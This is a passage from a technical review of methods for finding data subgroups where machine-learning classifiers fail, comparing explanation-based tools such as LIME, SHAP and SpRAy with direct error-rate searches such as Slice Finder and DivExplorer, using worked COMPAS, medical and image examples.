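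SpRAy also grouped images by properties that the researchers weren't looking for. In Camelyon17, it separated a few images with a black bar that appeared in only one class. In Blond, it often grouped people by background colour. The networks may have used these features as shortcuts, in which case the clusters were informative even though they failed this test. The researchers had no labels for either property, so they couldn't check.

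The researchers knew which shortcut they wanted to find, and an analyst without that knowledge would probably do worse. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so the researchers tried many settings and drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots. The choice of network layer mattered most, and the best layer differed between datasets. The clarity of the heatmaps did not predict how well they would cluster. Those for the celebrity portraits were easy to interpret but often clustered badly, while poorer ones for Squares clustered well.

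The researchers then used the group labels to correct the networks with four methods. DFR retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group, Group DRO gives more weight to groups with high losses, and P-ClArC and RR-ClArC suppress the network's internal representation of the shortcut. A fifth method, CFKD, needs no group labels. It alters images until the network changes its answer, asks a teacher whether the true class has also changed, and adds the images whose true class hasn't changed to the training data. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four groups in each test set, and the two middle columns also average over the four methods that need labels.

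| Dataset | Uncorrected | True labels | SpRAy labels | CFKD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 67.9% | 69.8% | 94.5% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 82.2% | 78.1% | 91.5% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 62.1% | 58.8% | 79.6% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 79.9% | 76.7% | 75.4% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 79.6% | 74.2% | 83.9% |

SpRAy's labels preserved about two-thirds of the improvement on Smiling, but less than a third on Camelyon17 and Follicles. CFKD did best on four of the five datasets, but it had an advantage because its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on balanced data.

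Small differences in this table mean little. On symmetric Squares, RR-ClArC reached 79.6% with the true labels and 86.8% with SpRAy's, although the two sets were almost identical. The researchers chose between versions of each corrected network by accuracy on validation data that had only two images in each small group, so luck strongly influenced the results.

The averages also don't show that some corrections lowered accuracy in the worst group. On Camelyon17, the uncorrected network's worst-group accuracy was 42.1%. With the true labels, all four methods raised it, to between 54.9% and 75.6%. With SpRAy's labels, DFR raised it to 57.5%, but the other three methods lowered it to between 32.2% and 38.6%.

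## Measuring error rates on subgroups directly

Clustering explanations gives an analyst groups to examine, but measuring their error rates still requires labels. An analyst who has labels can instead compute the error rates of many subgroups directly and keep those with the highest. This requires only each case's recorded properties, its true label and the classifier's prediction.

### Slice Finder

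Chung and colleagues developed Slice Finder, which describes each subgroup by conditions on the columns of a table, such as "education = doctorate". It compares the subgroup S with all the other cases, S′, using a loss ψ. This is normally the log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the right answer. The effect size φ measures how far apart the two losses are:

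φ = √2 · (ψ(S) − ψ(S′)) / √(σ²(S) + σ²(S′))

Here σ² is the variance of the individual losses, so an effect size of 1 means that the averages differ by about one standard deviation. Slice Finder also runs Welch's t-test, which takes the sizes of the two groups into account:

t = (ψ(S) − ψ(S′)) / √(σ²(S)/|S| + σ²(S′)/|S′|)

The 1,000-case example from the start shows why both are necessary. If an error has a loss of 1 and a correct prediction has a loss of 0, the subgroup with 20 errors in 50 cases has an effect size of 1.0 and a t of 5.3. A subgroup with two errors in five cases has nearly the same effect size, 0.93, but its t is only 1.6, so its high error rate could easily be due to chance.

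Slice Finder first tests subgroups defined by one condition. It reports those that pass both tests and doesn't divide them further. It adds a second condition to those that fail, then a third, until it has found as many subgroups as the user asked for. This order favours large subgroups with short descriptions.

Chung and colleagues tried it on a random forest that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The largest subgroup the search reported was married people, with an effect size of 0.58, followed by husbands (0.52) and wives (0.46). These groups overlap, since husbands and wives are married. Married people make up nearly half of the 30,000 cases, and the search doesn't divide them further to find a smaller group on which the classifier does worse. A high log loss doesn't necessarily mean a high error rate, since a classifier that always gives the right answer a probability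 of 0.55 makes no errors but has a loss of 0.60.

The same paper tested k-means clustering, which groups similar inputs without looking at errors. The clusters had an average effect size of around zero, so similarity alone was a poor guide to where the model failed.

### DivExplorer

DivExplorer, by Pastor and colleagues, measures every subgroup above a chosen minimum support. It adapts frequent-itemset mining, which finds combinations of values that often occur together. Adding a condition never makes a subgroup larger, so once a subgroup falls below the minimum support, the program can skip every smaller subgroup within it. Divergence can't be used to skip subgroups in this way because it can rise or fall with each added condition.

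While counting a subgroup's members, the program also counts their outcomes. For the false alarm rate, it counts each person with a negative true label as either a false alarm or a correct prediction and ignores everyone else. With a minimum support of 1%, the search took less than 20 seconds on five of six datasets and less than 150 seconds on the sixth.

The analyst has to divide continuous columns into ranges beforehand. If a range is split into finer ones, at least one part will have a divergence at least as far from zero as the whole range's, because the whole range's divergence is a weighted average of its parts' divergences. However, the program will not report that part if it falls below the minimum support.

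Pastor and colleagues compared the two programs on 50,000 artificial cases with ten binary attributes, *a* to *j*. They trained a classifier to recognise cases where *a* = *b* = *c*, then reversed half of the test labels for those cases. If the classifier had learned the original rule perfectly, its error rates would be as follows.

| Subgroup | Error rate |
| --- | --- |
| All cases | 12.5% |
| *a* = 0 | 12.5% |
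| *a* = 0 and *b* = 0 | 25% |
| *a* = 0, *b* = 0 and *c* = 0 | 50% |

DivExplorer ranked the two correct subgroups (all three attributes 0, or all three 1) highest. With its default settings, Slice Finder stopped after reporting the six pairs of attribute values contained in those subgroups, because the pairs already met its required effect size. It found the full combinations only when the researchers raised the required effect size to 1.65, which they could do because they already knew the correct subgroups.

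### A COMPAS subgroup, condition by condition

In the COMPAS data on 6,172 defendants, African-American men aged 25 to 45 with more than three prior offences had the highest false alarm rate of any subgroup with at least 10% support, the 30.8% reported earlier. This subgroup has 13% support, or about 800 people.

To judge whether chance could explain a divergence, DivExplorer treats the unknown rate as a quantity that could initially be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. After k⁺ false alarms and k⁻ correct predictions, its estimate of the rate is

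μ = (k⁺ + 1) / (k⁺ + k⁻ + 2)

and the uncertainty around μ shrinks as the counts grow. The program then compares the subgroup with the whole dataset using a t-value, here 7.1, which rules out chance for practical purposes. Working backwards from this value, only about 220 of the 800 people can have been non-reoffenders, the only ones who could be false alarms.

The next question is which of the four conditions matter. Pastor and colleagues report enough figures to add them one at a time.

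| Condition added | False alarm rate | Divergence | Change in divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| African-American | 13.9% | 5.1 points | +5.1 |
| Male | 15.0% | 6.2 points | +1.1 |
| More than three priors | 26.7% | 17.9 points | +11.7 |
| Aged 25 to 45 | 30.8% | 22.0 points | +4.1 |

The changes depend on the order. If "male" comes last instead of second, it adds 0.9 points rather than 1.1. DivExplorer removes this dependence with Shapley values, which average each condition's change over all possible orders (24 for four conditions). For a condition α in a subgroup I, the contribution is

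Δ(α | I) = Σ over J ⊆ I∖{α} of [ |J|! (|I| − |J| − 1)! / |I|! ] · [ Δ(J ∪ α) − Δ(J) ]

where J is any set of the other conditions, including the empty set. The contributions add up to the subgroup's divergence. Here the number of priors contributes the most, followed by race, then age, and being male adds little.

SHAP uses the same formula to divide a single prediction, but it has to run the model on artificial mixtures of feature values. DivExplorer doesn't, because each Δ(J) is a rate among real defendants. The contributions still don't show what the score uses. Race could contribute because of some other property that differs between racial groups, and two conditions that always occur together each get half the credit.

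Adding a condition to a subgroup can also remove most of its divergence from the average. African-American men had a false alarm rate 6.2 points above the average, but for those with no priors the gap was only 0.9 points. An analyst who reported only the larger group would miss this difference.

Which subgroup is worst depends on the error measure. Ranked by plain error rate, it was African-American defendants under 25 with less than a week in jail, whose divergence was 9.8 points. The minimum support matters even more. *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* (Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, 2021) later lowered it from 10% to 1.75%, or about 100 people. The highest false alarm rate was then 68%, among men under 25 with more than three priors. The score missed only 36% of the reoffenders in this group, against 70% overall, so it marked a much larger share of these men as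 high risk, both correctly and incorrectly.

The 68% is a rough estimate. The published rate and t-value fit 15 false alarms among only 22 men who did not reoffend, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 84%. The support threshold doesn't prevent such small samples, because it counts all the defendants in a subgroup, including those who reoffended. Still, the high false alarm rate is very unlikely to be due to chance, since a group with the overall rate of 8.8% would produce 15 or more false alarms in 22 less than once in a billion times.

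### Decision trees and word patterns

A long list of overlapping subgroups can be hard to use. On the income data, DivExplorer found 4,534 subgroups with at least 5% support. Forty remained after removing every subgroup in which at least one condition changed the divergence by five points or less.

PERFEX, by Walraven and colleagues, produces a short list of subgroups by fitting a decision tree to the classifier's performance. At each step, it picks the available two-way split of the data with the largest difference in accuracy, or in another measure the analyst chooses. Each leaf, or final branch, is a subgroup with a short description. In one case study, a model correctly predicted how people travelled for 91% of 40,266 trips. However, it recognised only 7% of the public transport trips in a leaf where public transport took more than half an hour and cost more than €0.74, and cycling took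 about half an hour or less. The leaf contains 4,163 trips, but the paper doesn't specify how many were by public transport, so the uncertainty of the 7% is unknown.

The researchers built trees for five classifiers on each of five datasets, then remeasured each leaf's accuracy on new data. The average change per leaf ranged from 1.1 to 9.5 percentage points and was generally largest for the smallest dataset. For one classifier that predicted whether a room was occupied, leaf accuracy ranged from 20.6% to 98.8% but changed by only 3.6 points on average, so the large differences between leaves persisted on new data.

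A tree puts each case in exactly one leaf, so it can't return two overlapping subgroups. It can also miss combinations of features. In the artificial data above, splitting on *a*, *b* or *c* alone shows no difference in accuracy, so nothing would lead PERFEX to split on any of them first.

Text needs a different approach because a vocabulary has thousands of words, and some may mean the same thing. PREMISE, the algorithm in *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors*, looks for word combinations that occur mainly in misclassified texts or mainly in correctly classified ones. A pattern can include alternatives, such as "what" with either "color" or "colour".

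PREMISE chooses patterns by how much they compress the data. Suppose a classifier gets 20 of 100 texts wrong, and a word appears in ten texts. Listing which ten takes log₂ C(100, 10), or about 44 bits. If all ten are among the errors and we already know which texts were misclassified, the list takes only log₂ C(20, 10), or about 17 bits. If two are errors and eight are not, as expected by chance, listing the two groups separately takes about 42 bits, and the small saving is less than the number of bits needed to describe the pattern. PREMISE keeps adding, extending and merging patterns as long as this shortens the total description of the patterns and the data.

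The researchers applied the method to Visual7W, a model that answers multiple-choice questions about pictures with 54% accuracy. The patterns linked to errors included "how many", "what" with "color", and "on top of", which suggest trouble with counting, colours and positions. A newer model, LXMERT, shared the counting pattern but not the colour or position patterns. One pattern linked to correct answers was "clock" with "time". Questions containing these words usually had a placeholder for an unknown word as their official answer, so the model got credit for choosing the placeholder.

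They also examined a model that finds names in text, whose F1 score dropped from 0.93 on its original dataset to 0.61 on a more varied one. PREMISE returned 190 patterns, and Anchors, applied to each error separately, returned about 4,100. The researchers then took the 50 patterns that compressed the data most and retrained the model on five example sentences for each. F1 rose to 0.67, compared with 0.62 when they chose sentences at random. This random control, which many repair experiments omit, makes the result good evidence that the patterns identified real weaknesses.

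### Images without recorded groups

Images have no columns to search, so *DOMINO* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) instead uses an embedding, a list of numbers that represents an image's content. The embeddings come from models such as CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions and so represents images and phrases in the same space.

Domino then clusters the pictures by content and by error at the same time. It assumes that each cluster j has a typical region of the embedding space, a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of predictions. It fits the clusters by maximising the total log-likelihood of the data, in which a picture with embedding z, true label y and prediction ŷ has the likelihood

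Σⱼ P(j) · P(z | j) · P(y | j)^γ · P(ŷ | j)^γ

If γ is zero, this is ordinary clustering by content. As γ increases, Domino gives more weight to separating different kinds of error, such as birds the model missed and empty skies it labelled as birds. Finally, Domino describes each cluster with the phrase whose embedding best matches what distinguishes the cluster from its class.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings, each with a real or simulated model that did worse on at least one known group. These groups were rare in the training data, lacked a feature that usually accompanied the class, or had many wrong labels. Domino identified the group in 36% of settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For natural images, the phrase it ranked first named the group correctly in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of group.

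The group went undetected in nearly two-thirds of the settings. Domino also did worse than a very simple baseline on groups that lacked a usual accompanying feature. The baseline sorts pictures by true label and prediction. It probably works because a model that relies on sky to recognise birds makes most of its false detections on pictures of sky without birds, so the false detections already form the right group.

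*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that works only on concept bottleneck models. These networks first predict named concepts, such as "blond hair", and then predict the class from those concepts alone. The method takes the misclassified pictures, finds the concepts that most influenced their predictions, and clusters the pictures by their scores for those concepts. It describes each cluster by the concepts that most determine which pictures belong to it.

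The researchers compared it with Domino on four datasets with known failing groups. They planted the groups in MNIST-Sum, and the other three datasets have well-known biases. Each score is the share of the ten most typical pictures in the best-matching cluster that belonged to the known group. The scores are for models that learned concepts and classes together.

| Dataset | Known failing groups | Domino | CB-SLICE |
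| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water, waterbirds on land | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| CelebA | Blond men, women with heavy make-up | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| MetaShift | Cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| MNIST-Sum | Pairs of 1s without the usual red colour, rare pairs of 2s | 0.41 | 1.00 |

CB-SLICE scored higher on all four, although the gap on MetaShift is within the variation between runs. But it had two advantages. The concepts it searched included the ones that define the failing groups, such as the background in Waterbirds. An analyst with those annotations could search them directly with DivExplorer. CB-SLICE also clusters only errors, which removes the correctly classified pictures that can make a group less distinct.

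But the clusters contain no correct predictions, so they have no meaningful error rates. The model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly. In one cluster of misclassified landbirds, CB-SLICE attributed the errors mainly to the model wrongly predicting the concept "medium size", which belongs to a waterbird 94% of the time. To find out how often this mistake leads to a misclassification, the analyst would have to count all the landbirds for which the model makes it, including those it classifies correctly.

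Scores based on known groups also can't measure whether a person would recognise what a cluster has in common. Later studies tested this with volunteers.

### Many tests and small samples

If an analyst tests 1,000 subgroups at the 5% level and none has a truly elevated error rate, about 50 will look significant. The false alarms also tend to resemble one another. A chance concentration of errors among older men may appear again among older married men and older men in cities, and the analyst may mistake the repetition for confirmation.

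The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of 1,000 subgroups would need a p-value below 0.00005. This prevents nearly all false alarms but misses many real failures. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most kq/m, and accepts the first k. Under certain assumptions about how the tests are related, at most a share q of the accepted findings should be false on average. Slice Finder uses a third method, α-investing, because the number of tests isn't known in advance. This method starts with a set amount of allowed error, uses some on each test and regains some with each significant result.

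DivExplorer gives a t-value for each subgroup, but Pastor and colleagues describe no correction for the number of subgroups tested. About 12 of the 4,534 subgroups in the income data would reach a t of 3 in either direction by chance. The COMPAS subgroup with a t of 7.1 would still be significant after such a correction. PREMISE also filters patterns without a correction, at the 1% significance level, and relies on compression to remove the false ones that pass.

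In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) propose calibrating the search with decoys. Their procedure, JANUS, starts from a fixed list of yes-or-no properties and half the data.

1. For each property, calculate the error rate of the cases that have it minus that of the cases that don't.
2. Make decoys by shuffling a property's yes and no values among the cases, which keeps the group sizes but breaks any link with the errors.
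3. Choose the lowest threshold at which the estimated share of false findings is at most 10%.
4. On the other half of the data, confirm a property only if the difference has the same direction and is at least ten percentage points.

If R of the L real properties and D of the K decoys exceed the threshold, the estimated share of false findings is (L/K) · D / R. For example, if six of ten real properties exceed the threshold, at most 12 of 200 decoys can exceed it if the estimated share is to stay within 10%.

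The researchers audited the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 on three sets of questions. In one set, which they wrote, the model had to find a project's code by looking through linked tables. Its error rate was 65% when the path from the project to its code took three lookups and 7.5% when it took one. JANUS confirmed this property and five others, four of which also involved long chains of lookups. It confirmed no properties on samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2.

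The researchers then ran simulations to measure how often JANUS reports a pattern when none exists and how often it confirms a real difference of ten percentage points.

| Audit | Questions | Properties | False report, JANUS | False report, Benjamini–Hochberg | Real difference confirmed, JANUS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linked tables | 160 | 10 | 3.3% | 1.4% | 3.3% |
| MuSiQue | 150 | 7 | 2.6% | 1.6% | 3.7% |
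| LongBench v2 | 115 | 41 | 8.5% | 1.4% | 1.5% |

JANUS's decoys and the standard Benjamini–Hochberg correction used the same check on the second half of the data. Benjamini–Hochberg, set to the same 10%, gave fewer false reports and confirmed the same six properties in the real audit, so the decoys had no advantage. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 on LongBench v2 reduced false reports from 8.4% to 3.7%, still more than with Benjamini–Hochberg. The check on the second half was more useful than the decoys, because without it JANUS would have reported a false pattern in 23% of the LongBench v2 simulations.

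The last column shows how far apart the two error rates must be for JANUS to have an 80% chance of confirming a real pattern. Because the samples are so small, the required difference is 36 to 47 percentage points, depending on the audit. Finding no patterns on the public benchmarks is therefore no evidence that the model's errors there are evenly spread.

Measuring accuracy precisely on a small subgroup requires a large labelled dataset. Walraven and colleagues calculate that measuring an accuracy near 50% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 384 cases. If the subgroup makes up 1% of the data, getting that many cases takes a labelled dataset of about 38,400.

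An analyst can't search for a property that nobody recorded, however much data there is, but a related column may give a hint. Suppose a classifier's error rate is 40% for patients with an unrecorded condition and 5% for everyone else. If 30% of the patients in one hospital ward have the condition, the ward's error rate will be 15.5%. A search will find the ward, but the analyst will then have to work out what is different about its patients.

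## How explanations and measured error rates compare

A subgroup's error rate depends on the true labels, which LIME never uses. If someone reversed every label in a two-class test set, an error rate of 5% would become 95%, but the LIME explanation of every case would stay the same. Averaging or clustering the explanations doesn't add the labels, so it can't measure the error rate either.

### Same explanations, different error rates

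Suppose a classifier predicts a disease whenever a patient's blood test result is high, and ignores which hospital the patient attends. The test set has 900 patients from Hospital A and 100 from Hospital B, and half of the patients from each hospital have a high result. The classifier misclassifies 5% of patients at Hospital A and 40% at Hospital B, which has faulty testing equipment. The overall error rate is 8.5%.

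The explanations don't reveal the failing subgroup, because they attribute every prediction to the blood test at both hospitals. The same was true of the earlier classifier that used only x but failed where y was high. A direct search would immediately find the subgroup "hospital = B", with a support of 10% and a divergence of 31.5 percentage points.

Error rates can miss a shortcut when the test data contain the same shortcut as the training data. For example, one classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow behind them, and LIME could highlight that snow even when the classifier correctly identified a wolf. Error rates would also reveal this shortcut if they were calculated separately for each animal with and without snow.

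| | Snow | No snow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wolf | Mostly right | Mostly wrong |
| Husky | Mostly wrong | Mostly right |

To fill in this table, an analyst needs a record of which photographs contain snow, and some photographs of huskies on snow or wolves without it. LIME requires neither, but it can't show how often the classifier fails on huskies in snow. It can only suggest a property worth recording, such as snow. The analyst can then collect photographs for the empty cells and count the errors.

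### Testing whether explanations differ between groups

Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, propose a statistical test that compares a model's explanations between two groups of people. They define equal treatment as independence between the explanations and group membership:

S(f, X) ⊥ Z

S(f, X) is the set of SHAP values that explain the predictions of model f, and Z is the group each person belongs to. The test has three steps.

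1. Train the model on one part of the data.
2. Compute SHAP values for a second part, leaving out the group itself, and train another classifier, the inspector, to predict each person's group from these values alone.
3. Measure the inspector's AUC on a third part. Under equal treatment it should be about 0.5, as for guessing.

The test can detect differences between groups that cancel out in the predictions. In one of the paper's examples, a model adds two features. The first averages 2 in one group and −2 in the other, and the second does the reverse. The sums have the same distribution in both groups, so comparing predictions shows no difference, but the inspector can easily separate the groups by which feature raised the output. If the SHAP values have the same distribution in both groups, the predictions must too, because the SHAP values add up to the prediction minus a constant.

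The researchers compared pairs of racial groups in US census data, using a model that predicts income. Inspectors that used the SHAP values had higher AUCs than those that used only the predictions. Education contributed more to the differences than working hours did.

The test doesn't use true labels, so it measures unequal treatment, not error. The blood-test classifier would pass with an AUC of about 0.5, even though its error rate is eight times as high at Hospital B. A model could also fail the test yet be equally accurate for both groups, for instance if a disease has different symptoms in men and women and the model has learned both sets correctly.

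"Unequal treatment" is also broader here than it sounds. The model that adds two features applies the same formula to everyone, and a model that uses only age would fail the test whenever one group is older than the other. When an inspector's accuracy is better than chance, the safer conclusion is that the model relies on features whose values differ between the groups, which may or may not be legitimate. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, makes the stronger claim that such accuracy proves the model treats the groups differently.

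The test does not flag group differences that have no effect on the model. In a simulation by Mougan and colleagues, the groups differed in a feature that the model didn't need. The inspector's AUC stayed near 0.5, while an inspector trained on the raw features detected a difference. The test can also be used after deployment, when the true outcomes needed to count errors may never become available.

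### Explaining the loss instead of the prediction

When labels are available, an analyst can bring them into the explanation by explaining the model's loss. For a case with true label y, the value of knowing a set of features S is

v(S) = ℓ(f_∅, y) − ℓ(f_S, y)

where ℓ is the loss, f_S is the model's average output given only the features in S, and f_∅ is its average output given none. Each feature's attribution is its Shapley value for v, which is the average amount by which adding that feature reduces the loss. A positive attribution means that the feature brought the output closer to the truth, and a negative one means that it made the output worse.

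Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, used this idea to monitor a model that predicts how long hospital procedures will take. Their data covered 147,000 procedures with 2,185 features. They trained the model on the first year of data and simulated its use over the next three years. They then plotted each feature's contribution to the loss over time.

The researchers had deliberately swapped the codes for operating rooms 6 and 13 two-thirds of the way through the data. The swap was not visible in the model's overall loss, but the plot for room 6 changed sharply when it occurred. The other two examples are more persuasive because the researchers hadn't planted them. A temporary increase in the loss from the "general anaesthesia" feature led them to a set of procedures affected by a previously unnoticed fault in the electronic records. The "atrial fibrillation"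 feature gradually went from helping the model to harming it, because new technology and staffing had changed how long a treatment for that condition took. The p-value for this trend was 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁹, so it would remain significant after a correction for testing all 2,185 features.

This kind of monitoring needs a true label for every case. A procedure's duration is known the same day, but the same paper also describes a model that predicts deaths over 20 years, and those labels can take years to arrive. The fast, exact algorithm the researchers used works only for models built from decision trees.

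*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) introduced SAGE (Shapley Additive Global Importance), which works with any model and gives each feature one value for a whole dataset. That value is the average of the feature's loss attributions over all cases. The values add up to the amount by which the model reduces loss compared with always giving its average output.

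SAGE estimates these averages directly, by sampling cases and orders in which to add the features, instead of explaining every case first. This took between 100 and 10,000 times fewer runs of the model, and the estimates come with confidence intervals. Covert and colleagues tested SAGE on data from a bank's marketing campaign by corrupting one feature at a time, such as by shifting the month by one or giving call durations in seconds instead of minutes. Accuracy fell each time, and a change in the corrupted feature's SAGE value identified the cause. *iSAGE* (2023) adapts the method to continuous streams of data, which would suit this kind of monitoring.

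SAGE is not clearly better than simpler measures of importance. Covert and colleagues retrained models on thousands of subsets of features and measured how closely each subset's total importance correlated with the retrained model's loss. On the bank data, the correlation was 0.994 for SAGE and 0.992 for a permutation test, which shuffles one column at a time and measures how much the model's performance drops. On a credit dataset, both scored 0.957.

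SAGE scores also depend on how missing features are filled in. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) objects that SAGE can give importance to features the model doesn't use, because they are correlated with ones it does. This happens because SAGE's formal definition fills in missing features with values that are realistic given the known ones. In practice, Covert and colleagues draw the missing values without regard to the known ones. An unused feature then gets no importance, but the model has to process combinations of values that may never occur in reality. A low score also doesn't mean that a developer should remove the feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points to counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen in which Shapley scores are a poor guide to which features to keep.

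### Which feature gets the blame

Loss attribution still may not identify the subgroup. Suppose the classifier in the hospital example outputs 1 for a high blood test result and 0 for a low one, and the loss is the squared error. With no information, the output is 0.5 and the loss is 0.25. The blood test reduces the loss by 0.25 when the prediction is correct and raises it by 0.75 when the prediction is wrong. The average reduction is therefore 0.95 × 0.25 − 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.20 at Hospital A and −0.15 at Hospital B.

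The analyst could also train a second model to predict errors and then explain that model. The table shows all three approaches, assuming that errors are equally common among high and low test results.

| What the analyst explains | Feature | Hospital A | Hospital B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The prediction | Blood test | ±0.5 | ±0.5 |
| | Hospital | 0 | 0 |
| The reduction in loss, on average | Blood test | 0.20 | −0.15 |
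| | Hospital | 0 | 0 |
| The error rate predicted by a second model | Blood test | 0 | 0 |
| | Hospital | −3.5 points | +31.5 points |

Loss attribution shows that the blood test increases the classifier's loss at Hospital B, but only if the analyst thinks to average the attributions by hospital. The hospital feature's attribution is zero in every case because the classifier doesn't use it. The blood test's SAGE value over the whole dataset is 0.165, which doesn't reveal the problem.

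Only the second model gives weight to the hospital, since knowing the hospital helps predict an error. In this simple case, the hospital's attribution equals the divergence from a direct count, so the explanation provides no extra information. The explanation could be more useful with many continuous features, because the analyst doesn't have to divide them into ranges first.

*Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional*, the paper on cardiovascular risk discussed earlier, takes this approach. An analyst can rank the features and plot a feature's values against its SHAP values to see where the predicted performance drops. Because the second model can be wrong, the paper also measures the classifier's actual AUC in increasingly large groups, from the 1% of cases with the lowest predicted performance to the whole dataset.

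### How well LIME and SHAP recover a planted rule

If a classifier does use the features that define a failing subgroup, its explanations ought to include them. Pastor tested this with the same random forests and 20 planted COMPAS rules that she used to compare LACE with Anchors. She compared the attributions a in each explanation with a "true" list t, which gives equal weight to the features in the rule and zero to the rest:

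similarity = (a · t) / (|a| |t|)

A perfect match scores 1. For a rule with two conditions, an explanation that gives all six features in the data the same weight scores 0.58, and one that gives all the weight to one of the two correct features scores 0.71.

| Method | Lowest average for a rule | Mean over the 20 rules | Highest average for a rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
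| SHAP | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| LACE | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

LIME's mean score is only a little better than the score for finding one condition and missing the other. LIME would get the same score if it gave each of the four irrelevant features about 60% as much weight as a planted one. For SHAP, the equivalent figure is about 36%. Some of this weight may be accurate, since Pastor left the rest of the data unchanged and the forest still used other features outside the planted group.

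Pastor also reports a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.33 for both LIME and SHAP, but these figures say little about either method. Both gave at least some weight to all six features, so they always included the two correct ones along with four others. (The precision implies that every rule had two conditions, although Pastor describes rules with two or three.)

LIME performed worse with more irrelevant features. On an artificial dataset with two features that determine the class and two random ones, its average similarity was 0.98. With eight random features, the average fell to 0.70 for a random forest and 0.73 for a neural network, while SHAP stayed above 0.99. LIME is therefore likely to produce a lot of noise when an analyst looks for subgroups in a table with dozens of columns.

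A small decision tree shows how this could mislead someone. The tree predicted that a defendant aged 25 to 45 with eight prior offences would reoffend, because he had between three and eight priors and was not over 45. LIME gave the priors a positive weight but the age a negative one, as if his age had counted against the prediction. SHAP gave both a positive weight.

Pastor chose all 100 cases for each rule from inside the planted group. An analyst looking for an unknown subgroup would have to find those cases among all the others, so these tests were easier than a real search in that respect.

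### A user study with four kinds of evidence

Pastor and colleagues also tested whether people could find a planted subgroup. They changed the COMPAS training data so that every defendant over 45 charged with a misdemeanour was labelled a reoffender, then trained a neural network on it. They left the test data unchanged, so the network would tend to wrongly predict reoffending for this group.

The participants were 35 computer science undergraduates who knew what classifiers and false positives were. All saw randomly chosen examples of correct and incorrect predictions, and three of the four groups also received about two pages of output from one tool. Each student then chose the five subgroups they thought errors affected most. An answer counted as a full hit if it included the planted subgroup, and as a partial hit if it included only "over 45" or only "misdemeanour".

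| Additional information | Full and partial hits combined |
| --- | --- |
| None | 20% |
| LIME explanations of 8 correct and 8 incorrect predictions, chosen at random | 37.5% |
| Slice Finder's subgroups, using its default settings | Not stated, but mostly partial hits |
| DivExplorer's top six subgroups by false alarm rate, and each attribute value's overall contribution | 88.9% |

The paper doesn't give the size of each group, but if the groups were roughly equal, the percentages fit 2 of 10 students with examples only, 3 of 8 with LIME and 8 of 9 with DivExplorer. With those counts, the difference between LIME and examples only could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.6 by Fisher's exact test). The difference between DivExplorer and LIME is borderline (p ≈ 0.05), and the difference between DivExplorer and examples only is clear (p ≈ 0.006).

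The task also suited DivExplorer. Both conditions in the planted subgroup were columns in the table, which is the best case for a direct search. The students had to name the subgroups with the most errors, and DivExplorer gave them a ranked list of subgroups with high false alarm rates, which probably included the answer. The LIME group had to infer it from 16 explanations, few of which may have come from the planted subgroup. Nobody combined the explanations for them or counted how often each attribute value occurred among the correct predictions. The study is good evidence against giving people a small random sample of LIME explanations, but it didn't test the more careful procedures described in earlier sections.

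Measuring error rates doesn't guarantee success either. Slice Finder reported "over 45" and "misdemeanour" separately and stopped before combining them, for the same reason it missed the three-way combinations in the artificial data. The students who used LIME had more full hits than those who used Slice Finder.

### Checking a suspected shortcut with SPIRE

In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) combine a test of what an image model uses with a count of its errors. They argue that reading image explanations is slow and unreliable, because the user has to interpret each one and then decide whether the interpretations form a consistent pattern. In their example, a heatmap for a photograph of a tennis player suggests that the model recognises the racket without relying on the person. But the model missed the racket when they removed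 the person, and still reported a racket when they removed only the racket.

To find out whether a model uses people to detect tennis rackets, SPIRE (Spurious Pattern Identification and Repair) takes the photographs that contain both, covers the people, and measures how often the prediction changes. It changed 63% of the time. This single number replaces a large set of heatmaps, but covering a person with a grey box also makes a photograph look unnatural, which could account for some of the changes.

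The researchers then measured the model's accuracy on unedited photographs, grouped by whether they contained a racket and whether they contained a person. The model detected 86.6% of rackets in photographs with people, but only 41.2% in photographs without people. About 99% of the racket photographs in the COCO dataset include a person. In those proportions, the overall detection rate would be about 86.1%, so the failure on photographs without people would be almost invisible in the average.

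A model that relies on people might detect rackets that aren't there when a person is present, or miss rackets when no person is present. The 63% can't show which kind of error is common, but the accuracy figures can. All of the model's false detections occurred in photographs with people, but they were rare. Among photographs without a racket, the model's accuracy was only 0.5 percentage points lower when a person was present. The subgroup where the model fails is photographs with a racket but no person.

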